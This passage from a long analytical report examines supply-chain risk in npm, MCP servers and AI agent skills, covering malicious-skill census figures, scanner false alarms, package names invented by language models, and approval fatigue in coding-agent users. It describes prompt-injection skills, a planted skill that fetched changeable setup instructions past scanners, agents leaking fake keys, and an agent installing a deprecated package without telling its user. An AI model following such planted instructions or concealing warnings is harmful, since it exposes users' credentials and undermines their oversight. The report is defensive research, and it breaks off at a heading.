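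The evidence for faster repairs is weakest. MCP added a login system within months, but the login system also attracted business customers, so MCP's local servers are a fairer comparison with install scripts. npm changed its default about ten years after Saccone's warning and about ten months after Shai-Hulud. Local MCP servers haven't yet caused a disaster on that scale, so we can't tell from their history whether the maintainers would act before one.

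## Measurements of whole ecosystems

Researchers have examined whole stores of packages, extensions, connectors and skills to find out how common weak and malicious tools are. Their estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from less than 1% to nearly half, mostly because they counted different things.

### How few npm accounts an attacker needs

In 2016 Saccone found that any one of 276 accounts could have infected a particular toolkit. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, did a similar calculation for all of npm. They used the public records of every release up to April 2018, covering 676,539 packages, to work out which packages depended on which.

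The researchers measured a package's influence by its reach, the number of other packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. If an invoice program uses a calendar package, and the calendar package uses a date package, the date package reaches both. A maintainer's reach combines the reach of every package that person can publish. 391 maintainers each reached more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015, and 20 maintainers together reached more than half of the registry. The researchers found those 20 by starting with the most influential maintainer and repeatedly adding whoever brought in the most new packages. This method doesn't always find the smallest group, so fewer maintainers might be enough.

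An average package relied on about 80 others, published by about 40 maintainers. Growth in these numbers slowed around 2016, and Zimmermann and colleagues suspected that the left-pad incident had made developers warier. They recounted dependencies without the packages of left-pad's author to check that his deletions hadn't caused the change. The slowdown fits Star and Ruhleder's idea that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks. But the average number of maintainers behind a package still almost doubled in the last three years of the data, so any new caution had limited effect.

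Concentration also makes protection easier. The researchers calculated that vetting about 140 of the most influential maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts. npm later took a similar step by requiring two-factor login for maintainers of its most popular packages.

Reach measures an attacker's opportunity and is a poor guide to actual harm. The event-stream package reached 5,466 others, and 1,165 packages reached at least as many, so an attacker had many equally good targets. Yet the event-stream attacker targeted the customers of a single bitcoin wallet.

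### How many packages need install scripts

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann et al., 2021) found install scripts in 2.2% of the npm packages it analyzed. The researchers downloaded the records of 1.63 million packages on June 7, 2021, excluded those that were removed, abandoned or unusable, and found install scripts in 33,249 of the rest. The share was about the same among popular packages. npm declined to block install scripts that year, when a common objection to blocking them was that too many packages needed them.

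Although only 2.2% of packages had install scripts, blocking them by default could have interrupted many developers' work, because a project usually installs many packages. If an average installation brings in 80 other packages, and each has a 2.2% chance of containing an install script, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.978⁸⁰, or about 83%. The true figure depends on which packages have the scripts, since a few very popular ones could affect most projects.

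Zahan and colleagues also examined the records of 3,635 packages that npm had removed as malicious, and found install scripts in 93.9% of them. That probably overstates how much attackers relied on scripts, because malware that runs during installation is easier to find than code hidden deep in a program, as in event-stream. Even so, the share is far higher than the 2.2% among npm packages overall. Four of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owned npm through GitHub, and they discussed their findings with GitHub's npm security specialists. Some people at npm's parent company therefore had good evidence by 2021, five years before npm changed the default, that install scripts were uncommon in ordinary packages and very common in known malware.

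The 2.2% figure has had a long life. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) still used it in March 2026.

### Chrome extensions that nobody updates

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) examines the whole store using historical records from ChromeStats. It reports that almost 350 million users were affected by "security-noteworthy" extensions, which contained malware, broke the store's rules or had a known vulnerability. That total includes users of both extensions built to steal data and legitimate ones with a bug, so it doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

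*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* reports that about 60% of extensions stayed in the store for one year, about 60% had never received an update, and half of those with known vulnerabilities were still available and still vulnerable two years after disclosure. Many extensions apparently have nobody who will adapt them to stricter rules, even if this would take no major changes, as Carlini and colleagues argued in 2012. Waiting for developers to fix their own extensions therefore leaves users exposed for years, but a store that enforces a new rule will lose many abandoned extensions.

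### Counting MCP servers

The first censuses of MCP servers used different lists and different tests. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them, using data from March 2025, four months after MCP's release. It also cites Li and Gao, who studied 67,057 entries in six registries and identified 833 vulnerable servers, or about 1.2% of the entries. Li and Gao looked mainly for naming attacks and problems in the listings, so the lower percentage doesn't show that servers became safer.

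*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,950 different server listings from six marketplaces in the summer of 2025. The researchers discarded 52.4% of these as empty placeholders, unmodified copies of other projects, or otherwise of little value. They studied the remaining 8,060 servers along with 341 client programs. At one marketplace, MCP Market, only 26.4% of the listed servers passed the filter. When the researchers checked 500 entries by hand, their filter for invalid servers was right 93.5% of the time.

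Guo and colleagues' figures on maintenance are less convincing. They wrote that they had excluded projects with no changes in the past 12 months, but also reported that 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for over a year. Those servers would have last changed by the summer of 2024, before MCP existed.

Of the 8,060 servers, 4,095 contained code for sensitive actions such as making network requests, running system commands or changing files. These servers are not necessarily faulty, since a server that manages files has to be able to change them.

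The client programs were slow to adopt new versions of the standard. By August 2025, five months after MCP introduced its newer way of connecting to remote servers, only 95 of the 341 clients supported it, while 339 could start a server on the user's own machine. A safety rule in a new version of MCP protects users only once they update their software, so most users got MCP's protections later than the dates in its changelogs.

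### Correcting a scanner's mistakes

Kraishan's much larger census covers all 21,643 servers in MCP's official public registry in August 2026, along with 72,606 records of their published versions. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers and searched it for 31 patterns associated with eight kinds of security problem.

The most common problem by far was open network access. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57%, for code that accepted connections from any network, accepted requests from any website, or turned off login. Because the scanner's patterns can also match harmless code, Kraishan checked a sample of 42 of these findings by hand and found that 30 were real, a precision of about 0.71. Applying that rate to all the flagged servers gives a corrected estimate of about 6.8%, or roughly 980 servers. Because the sample was small, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere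 from 5.4% to 7.9%.

The correction matters even more for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert their own commands into a program. The scanner flagged 1.06% of servers, but only 7 of the 42 findings Kraishan checked were real, so the estimate falls to 0.18%. Without the hand check, command injection would have looked more common than some problems that affect more servers.

Kraishan's correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the problems that the scanner missed. To estimate those, Kraishan inspected 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real problems in two. If those 120 were typical of the almost 250,000 files in the census, the scanner missed problems in about 4,000 files, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and both involved the same mistake in handling login tokens. Still, the corrected percentages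 could be well below the truth for some kinds of problem. One person also did all the checking, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

The scanner found no servers with obvious tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Researchers have often demonstrated this attack. The result suggests that crude versions were very rare in the registry, but attackers could have disguised their instructions well enough to avoid matching the scanner's patterns.

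Kraishan blames open network access on the templates and frameworks that developers start from, where the open setting is the easiest choice. This is plausible, and would make these servers another example of a convenient default spreading to people who never chose it. But the census didn't trace the servers back to their templates. Some developers may have opened a server deliberately because another system in front of it handles login. Their code would look the same as a copied default, so the census can't be used to tell the two apart.

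The share of weak servers also doesn't measure the share of users at risk. Half of the scanned servers had no stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. The scanner found serious problems in 7.5% of the most popular tenth, compared with 11.1% of all servers. But stars are a poor substitute for usage figures, since a company could rely heavily on a server that nobody has starred.

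### Servers that change under the same name

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 3,600 of these (40.6%, or 17% of the whole registry) had changed silently at least once, meaning that the server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same.

Most of these changes were edits to server descriptions, which may have been as minor as a corrected typo. These descriptions, which the registry limits to 100 characters, are separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads when choosing which tool to call. A more worrying change is that 370 servers, 4.2% of those with several versions, moved their remote address to a different host. A user who had approved one of these servers might then be sending data to an unfamiliar machine, and MCP would not notify them. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were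 routine, such as a change of hosting company, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry's 72,606 version records also contained no tool definitions, which give the model each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. A developer could change a tool from "read an invoice" to "read an invoice and email a copy" without any sign of the new behavior in the registry. The 40.6% figure includes harmless edits and misses changes like this one, so it could overestimate or underestimate silent drift in what servers do.

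Servers that had changed silently had almost three times the odds of a serious scanner finding. Kraishan suggests that silent changes and serious findings may both be signs of a poorly run project, and doesn't claim that one causes the other.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026, using 120 snapshots that covered 19,099 servers. Among registry entries that appeared in enough snapshots to compare, 75.2% never changed. The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes.

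Daily change rates can make drift look more widespread than it is, because the same servers kept changing. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If the servers that changed each day had been random, 36% would have changed at least once within 30 days, but Bharti found that only 11.9% had. For the short descriptions alone, the figure was 3.3%.

Bharti discloses in the paper that he or she runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial service that scans MCP servers. The paper recommends rechecking a server whenever its description changes and periodically rechecking the whole registry, and Bharti's service does both. A seller of scans could gain by exaggerating how fast servers change, but Bharti's main results suggest that they change slowly, and most of the data is public. Bharti also reported that about 4% of the service's current verdicts were for descriptions the registry no longer published,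 and that about half of those verdicts were already out of date when issued.

Like Kraishan, Bharti could see only the registry entry. A server that never changed its entry might have changed its tools every week.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that two marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, link to skills on GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. If a skill's author gives up their GitHub username, a stranger may be able to register it, create a project with the old name and supply any files to people who follow the marketplace's link. The researchers found 121 skills exposed in this way and registered the abandoned usernames to protect users. The typical affected skill on Skills.sh had 25 downloads, but one had more than 2,000.

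Nobody has yet measured drift in skills as Kraishan did for servers, and doing so would be harder. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.43 million skills and found that 58.7% shared a name with at least one other. Few of the skills included a version number or a list of the other software they needed.

### How many skills are malicious

Published rates of dangerous skills vary widely. In the table below, the last row comes from Liu and colleagues, and the other figures come from Holzbauer and colleagues, who also summarized earlier work.

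| What counted | Where | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| A warning from the marketplace | ClawHub | 46.8% |
| A warning from the marketplace | Skills.sh | 23.0% |
| A warning from at least one of five scanners | Skills.sh | 31.0% |
| A warning from all five scanners | Skills.sh | 0.12% |
| A security weakness | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 26.1% |
| Malicious behavior confirmed by two reviewers | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 0.16% |

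The lowest figure for confirmed malice is 0.16% of the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected from two community registries in January 2026. They searched the files for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads saved passwords, and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake access keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the keys to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed those 762 separately and agreed that 157 were malicious.

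The last two rows of the table involve the same two registries, yet one rate is about 160 times the other, mainly because the higher figure counts "risky" skills, including those whose authors made honest mistakes. A skill that stores a password carelessly is risky, even if its author isn't trying to steal anything. Calling all of these skills malicious overstates how many were written to do harm.

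The choice of scanner seems to affect the share of skills flagged more than the choice of registry does. Holzbauer and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner on two registries, and it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh. On ClawHub alone, different scanners flagged between 16.7% and 41.9% of skills. Part of the remaining difference between registries may be due to scripts, which 44% of ClawHub's skills contained, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere, giving scanners more code to flag.

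The scanners also rarely agreed about which skills were dangerous. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh, and 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner. Of those, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 skills were flagged by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues thought that many of these warnings came from looking at a skill without the project around it. A skill that tests passwords looks alarming by itself, but makes sense as part of a security tool. They used a language model to compare 2,887 flagged cases with the surrounding projects, and only 15 still looked suspicious. That is 0.52% of the cases that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. An attacker could get past this check by writing a convincing project to go with a malicious skill. The comparison also left out ClawHub, the site of the large campaign that Koi reported in February 2026,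 because skills there have no GitHub project to compare.

Liu and colleagues' estimate that 0.16% of skills are malicious is almost certainly too low. They rechecked a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed, and 1.9% of that sample were attacks they had missed. If the same share of all the unconfirmed candidates is malicious, there are about 78 more malicious skills and the rate rises to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that would run only under conditions that didn't arise during the 60-second test. If that share of the unconfirmed candidates were malicious too, the rate would be about 4.2%. That seems unlikely, because ordinary programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions. The rate could still be higher than 4.2%, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that had passed the first search.

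People disagree about individual skills as well. For *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), reviewers examined 359 skills that detectors had flagged. They judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be security tools usable for attack or defense, and 27 to be harmless. They couldn't settle the other 121. The malicious share of the flagged skills could be anywhere from 36% to 70%, depending on how many of the disputed cases are counted as malicious.

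A single attacker can also change the rate of malicious skills. One person or group made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, mostly by reusing a template with different brand names. If they had uploaded 850 copies instead, the rate would have risen from 0.16% to about 0.9% without any new attackers. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills in *Technical Report* (2026), but it counted copies republished under new names separately and hadn't had time to review everything its scanner flagged. Its count is therefore a poor estimate of both the number of attackers and the total number of malicious skills.

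None of these figures measures harm to users. Liu and colleagues watched skills steal fake keys in a laboratory, which shows what the skills were built to do but not whether they ever stole real keys from anyone. A malicious skill would count once whether it fooled thousands of people or was never installed.

Marketplaces can miss malicious skills even when they issue many warnings. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a search of seven registries in which a new detector flagged 620 skills and human reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of these 400, 262 were previously unreported skills on ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, three marketplaces that already had security checks.

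## Experiments on agents, people and scanners

A harmful tool that gets into a public store may still be stopped before it does damage. The agent may choose a different tool or refuse to follow the harmful tool's instructions, the person in charge may withhold approval, and a scanner may flag the tool before anyone installs it. Researchers have mostly tested these checks one at a time, often with harmful tools they built themselves.

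### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An agent that tries to install one normally gets an error. But anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, so an attacker could publish malware under a name that models tend to invent. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues gave programming questions to 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 and collected 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

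Those models are long out of date. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) has the newest comparable figures. It tested five newer models with the same questions in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Invented names made up 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. The lowest rate hadn't improved since the earlier study, where the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 3.59%. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with the commercial ones.

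Even this comparison may overstate the newer models' advantage. The first versions of Churilov's study counted some correct code as mistaken, because Python code often loads a package under a different name from the one used to install it (Pillow loads as PIL), and they also used an old list of packages. Fixing these and smaller problems cut every model's rate by about a fifth. Under the old method, which was closer to Spracklen's, the same five models had rates between 4.6% and 6.1%, about the same as the commercial average from 2024.

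Smaller models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Giving the models retrieved information cut this to 11.5%.

An invented package name is harmful only if someone has registered it. People had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If 3% of answers contain an invented name, and 1% of those names get registered, about 3 answers in 10,000 would point to a newly registered package, which might well be harmless. An attacker could improve these odds by choosing names that models repeat often, and 104 of the names came from all five models.

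Churilov accidentally left a list of these shared names public for six months, which made it possible to check whether publishing them attracted attackers. Someone registered one of the 104 names, with an empty package. The registration rate was about the same for unpublished names, but the groups were too small to reliably detect a rise smaller than one from 1% to about 10%.

Unlike Churilov's models, an agent can look up a package before installing it, but checking that the package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Churilov didn't count a name as invented if a package was already using it, so the published rates leave out some bad recommendations. They also leave out at least 23 suggested names whose packages the registries had previously removed as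 malware.

### Abandoned connectors and hostile skills

Agents also choose real tools that nobody maintains. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Glow Labs read transcripts of real coding sessions. In one example, a user asked for a GitHub connector, and the agent chose an old sample server from Anthropic instead of GitHub's own MCP server. The sample server's project had been archived, with a notice that it would get no more security updates.

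Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the name seems to have come from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old server. These percentages help explain why agents choose abandoned servers, but they don't show how often agents do so. The study had no comparison group of sessions in which agents chose well, and Glow sells security products. However, the study covered real work rather than laboratory tasks, and the same pattern appeared in several companies' agents.

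In one session, the agent looked the package up on npm, got a reply that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. A person might have made the same choice, but would have known about the warning. Agents could make an old problem with registries worse, because a maintainer's warning doesn't protect the user if the agent neither acts on it nor tells the user about it.

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models resist openly hostile tools. It ran malicious skills in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and access keys. The study gave 150 skills with harmful code to Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed runs with 236 skills, which also included other kinds of attack.

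On the seven kinds of code attack that both models faced, Claude showed some awareness of the threat in 69.3% of cases and Gemini in 29.6%. The researchers counted a model as aware if it used words such as "malicious" or "warning", even if it then carried out part of the attack. Claude refused outright in only 11.3% of its runs, but it leaked a marker hidden among the fake credentials once in 150 runs, while Gemini leaked it 12 times in 236.

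The researchers call this comparison preliminary because the two models didn't receive the same skills. They also wrote the malicious skills themselves, and a patient attacker might disguise one better. Both models are older than those leading companies now offer, so the leak rates are a poor guide to current agents. But newer agents may still notice an attack without refusing to carry it out. A warning halfway through an attack helps only if the user is watching and the damage isn't already done.

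### How closely people look before approving

People ignored permission requests long before coding agents existed. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied Android users, whose phones then listed an app's permissions before installing it. They found that most people paid little attention to the list and often misunderstood it.

A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, whereas people installed apps only occasionally. Anthropic tested how well people notice a dangerous command disguised as an ordinary one. According to Hyrax, a software vendor that relayed the results, people blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated approval system blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

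This is more direct evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users, because the testers faced commands they should have refused. But Anthropic was promoting the automated system that did better. A fair comparison also requires knowing how many harmless commands the testers and the system each blocked, since a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The result applies best to well-disguised commands. People might do much better with an obvious one, such as a command to delete a whole project.

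Hyrax adds that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual prompts with little attention. This is plausible, but users may also reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to object to, such as a design they don't prefer, than a request to list the files in a folder.

The largest recent survey on the subject suggests that careful developers also approve actions without much thought. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who used coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

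Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a moderate benefit from careful habits is also possible. Reviewing code is a poor substitute for reviewing actions, because if an agent reads a password file while fixing a bug, the finished code may contain no sign of it.

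Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also face more prompts. Developers working on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

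Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. These are all correlations, so asking everyone to inspect changes might not make them more careful about approvals.

The sample doesn't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media and a paid survey site and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly. The answers are also self-reported, so the true rate of careless approval could be higher.

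Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. A short command can start a long script, and approving the command approves everything in the script. The reports come only from people who had problems, so they can't show how often a prompt prevents one.

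In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned them off. Several preferred to restrict an agent to a particular file or folder. The user sets such a limit once, at the start, and it still applies when they are tired.

### What scanners catch and what they flag by mistake

A scanner's high detection rate means little without a count of its false alarms. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that one program designed to detect prompt injection flagged all 3,944 malicious skills in their collection, but also all 4,000 harmless ones.

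Chen and colleagues built SkillsMetric to assess skills without running them. It checks for signs such as dangerous commands, disguised data, or code that reads a password and then contacts the internet. They tested it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they had made by adding attacks to real skills. At the threshold they chose, it caught 62.4% of the malicious skills, and 63.4% of its warnings were correct.

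SkillsMetric caught 26 of the 28 skills that stole data, but only 5 of the 12 that used prompt injection and none of the 11 that destroyed files. With only 11 skills of this last type, the true detection rate could be as high as about a quarter. Still, there is a convincing explanation for the misses. Code that deletes someone's work can look exactly like code that clears out temporary files, and the harm depends on which files the user wanted to keep.

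Chen and colleagues then ran the scanner on 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 1.75% of them. They inspected the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools. The scan covered only each skill's main text file, so it would have missed malicious code in the accompanying scripts.

MalSkillBench is a larger and more varied test. Its malicious skills include 703 that attackers had published and 3,214 that a language model wrote to cover a wide range of attacks. The researchers ran each generated skill with a coding agent and kept it only if they found evidence of the intended attack. For prompt injection, they also kept skills that the agent had recognized and refused, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents fall for attacks. For harmless skills, they used the most downloaded ones on ClawHub.

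| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Real malicious skills caught | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, did very well on the real skills but poorly on the full collection. The real skills are very similar. Two accounts published 81% of them, and most tried to make the user or agent install a fake program first. VirusTotal recognized 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware in ways like this, but only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys. The researchers also found many of the real skills through published security reports, so scanner companies could have learned about them before the test.

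If attackers keep using the same trick, VirusTotal is a good defense with almost no false alarms. If they switch to plain-language instructions, users should expect results closer to its low score on the full collection. The generated skills may exaggerate that threat, because the researchers made each kind of attack a roughly equal share of them, however rarely attackers use it.

The best scanner overall, the full version of Sentry Skill Scanner, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills. The detailed results show that it caught 97.6% of the prompt-injection skills, although the benchmark's abstract gives the impression that the strongest scanner fails on them. Its weakness was false alarms, with 937 on the 4,000 harmless skills.

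Malicious skills are rare in a real store, so a scanner's false alarms can far outnumber its correct warnings. Suppose 160 of a store's 100,000 skills are malicious, the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. At its benchmark rates, Sentry would catch about 157 of them but also flag about 23,400 harmless skills, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be right. VirusTotal would flag only about 100 harmless skills but, at its rate on the full collection, would miss about 125 malicious ones. Blocking everything Sentry flagged would anger thousands of honest authors, while only displaying the warnings would teach users to ignore them.

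Adding more scanners doesn't easily solve this. Guo and colleagues paired tools that detect malicious packages with tools that detect prompt injection. Some pairs caught every malicious skill, but they also flagged most of the harmless ones. The same step can be legitimate in one skill and an attack in another, so a scanner has to check whether the step fits the skill's stated purpose.

### The planted skill

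In June 2026 the security company AIR reported a test on real users. It built a skill for designing web pages and submitted it to a popular collection on GitHub, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR said the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

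The skill's files contained nothing malicious, but they directed the agent to an outside web page, controlled by AIR, for setup instructions. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by the skills.sh store, marked the skill as safe because they examined only the submitted files. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that agents following it would run a small program that sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

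Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the submission, its review and the skill on GitHub, where the file was still available that September. These show that the collection accepted the skill, but only AIR could count the agents. AIR counted them from the email addresses it received, so someone who used the skill several times would be counted more than once unless AIR removed duplicates.

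AIR had a commercial reason to make the result look alarming, because it was launching its own store of approved skills. *Partnering with Air*, published by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the company's method as finding a hole, publishing it and then shipping "the thing that closes it". SiliconANGLE reported that more than 20 companies were later using AIR's platform. The company's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent is unconfirmed.

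The headline of Constantin (2026), *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, makes the result sound broader than it was, because AIR tried only certain scanners. AIR also tested only one skill, which was designed to get past them, and had no ordinary malicious skill for comparison, so the test can't be used to estimate how many malicious skills scanners miss. The test also did not include a count of agents that read the changed page and refused to follow it.

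The weakness is well established. Three weeks earlier, another security company, Trail of Bits, had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Anthropic's documentation already warned that a skill which fetches outside pages is risky because the pages can change after someone has checked the skill. As with npm's install scripts, the people who ran the system had documented the danger before anyone demonstrated it at scale.

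AIR's test also suggests how several checks can fail together. If a scanner, an agent and a user each independently missed half of all malicious skills, only one malicious skill in eight would get past all three. But AIR's skill looked safe to all of them because the files were clean, the instructions resembled ordinary setup advice, and the collection had about 36,000 stars on GitHub. The skill also encouraged agents to handle the installation without bothering the user. A second scanner that read the same files would have added almost no protection, whereas a rule against following outside setup pages could have stopped the attack even if everyone had trusted the skill.

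## What happened when the rules changed

Since 2022, the owners of registries and code-hosting sites have tightened the rules on who may publish, what runs during installation and how soon a new release reaches users. They applied these rules to everyone at once or let people opt in, so no randomly chosen group kept the old rules for comparison. Most of the evidence is about how many people complied, what stopped working and which route attackers took next.

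### Two-factor login

Two-factor login stops a thief who has only a password, as the thief did in the 2018 eslint-scope attack. In 2022, npm began requiring it for maintainers of its most popular packages. GitHub started requiring it for code contributors in 2023, and PyPI extended it to every publishing account on January 1, 2024, as Robert notes.

GitHub said in 2024 that about 95% of the contributors it had told to enroll the year before had done so, but that figure doesn't measure how many thefts the rule prevented. From November 2022, npm's rule covered packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents, so a researcher could compare hijackings of packages just above and just below those cutoffs. However, hijackings are so rare that both groups might well have none.

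In 2022, PyPI labeled its most downloaded projects "critical" and told their maintainers that they would have to use two-factor login. One developer deleted his package, atomicwrites, and uploaded it again to get rid of the label. That removed old versions that other people's software needed, and PyPI's staff had to restore them.

Attackers can get past two-factor login with a fake login page that asks for both the password and the code, as happened to the maintainer of chalk and debug in September 2025. Physical security keys resist this because they check the website's address.

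Automated publishing is a bigger gap. A build machine can't type in a code, so npm issues tokens that skip the second factor. Aleinikov (2026), in *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works*, points out that such a token overrides a package's own two-factor setting. Microsoft found that the worm that spread from keyv in August 2026 checked whether each stolen npm token could publish packages and bypass the second factor.

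npm has been closing this gap in stages. It deleted all its older "classic" tokens in late 2025 (on December 9 according to Robert, in November according to Aleinikov). GitHub expected the newer tokens that skip the second factor to lose control over accounts and package settings in early August 2026. After they lose the power to publish directly, around January 2027, they will still be able to submit a release, which becomes public only when a person approves it with two-factor login.

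The main change hasn't happened yet, but once it does, a worm with a stolen token should produce unapproved releases instead of hundreds of infected packages. The change will also slow maintainers down. An agent that fixes a bug at 3 a.m. will be able to prepare the release, but if the project relies on such a token, the fix will have to wait until someone is awake to approve it.

### Trusted publishing

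Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential. PyPI introduced it in 2023 and npm in July 2025, and it is still optional on npm.

*Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes an attack on MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. On September 23, infected versions of one MemTensor package appeared on npm and of another on PyPI. The attackers had added code to the project's build procedures that captured its npm and PyPI tokens just before a release. With trusted publishing, the project would have had no stored tokens to capture. But anyone who can rewrite a project's build procedures may be able to make them publish malware directly.

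Attackers had already done something similar to AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages. According to Microsoft's (2026) reconstruction from public records, a stranger proposed a change to the project early on July 14, and an automated documentation preview ran the stranger's code with access to the project's secrets. About two hours later, someone using the project's bot account added malicious code, and the normal release procedure published it. The surviving records don't show exactly how the attacker got the bot's credentials.

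All five malicious versions went out through trusted publishing and, like keyv's three weeks later, carried valid certificates of origin.

Someone had demonstrated the weakness in the preview procedure on April 29, and a proposed fix had been under review for 58 days when the attack came. Robert reports that version 7 of checkout, GitHub's tool for fetching a project's code, no longer fetches a stranger's code by default in this kind of privileged procedure. GitHub made the same change to older versions on July 16, two days after the attack, though it may have planned this earlier.

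npm's own implementation had a flaw too. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, reports that npm checked the name of a trusted repository but not its permanent ID number. If a project abandoned its name on GitHub, a stranger could claim the name and publish as the project. Researchers who disclosed the flaw in October found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. GitHub responded by making trust settings expire after 48 hours if nobody validates them.

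Trusted publishing probably makes theft harder, because a credential that lasts minutes is less useful to a thief than one that lasts months. It also leaves records, which helped Microsoft trace the AsyncAPI attack almost minute by minute. But as Robert notes, it works only with a few large build services, so maintainers who publish from elsewhere still need tokens, and a failure at one of those services could affect many projects at once. Simply comparing hijackings among users and non-users would be misleading, because projects that adopt an optional protection are probably more careful in other ways.

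### After npm 12

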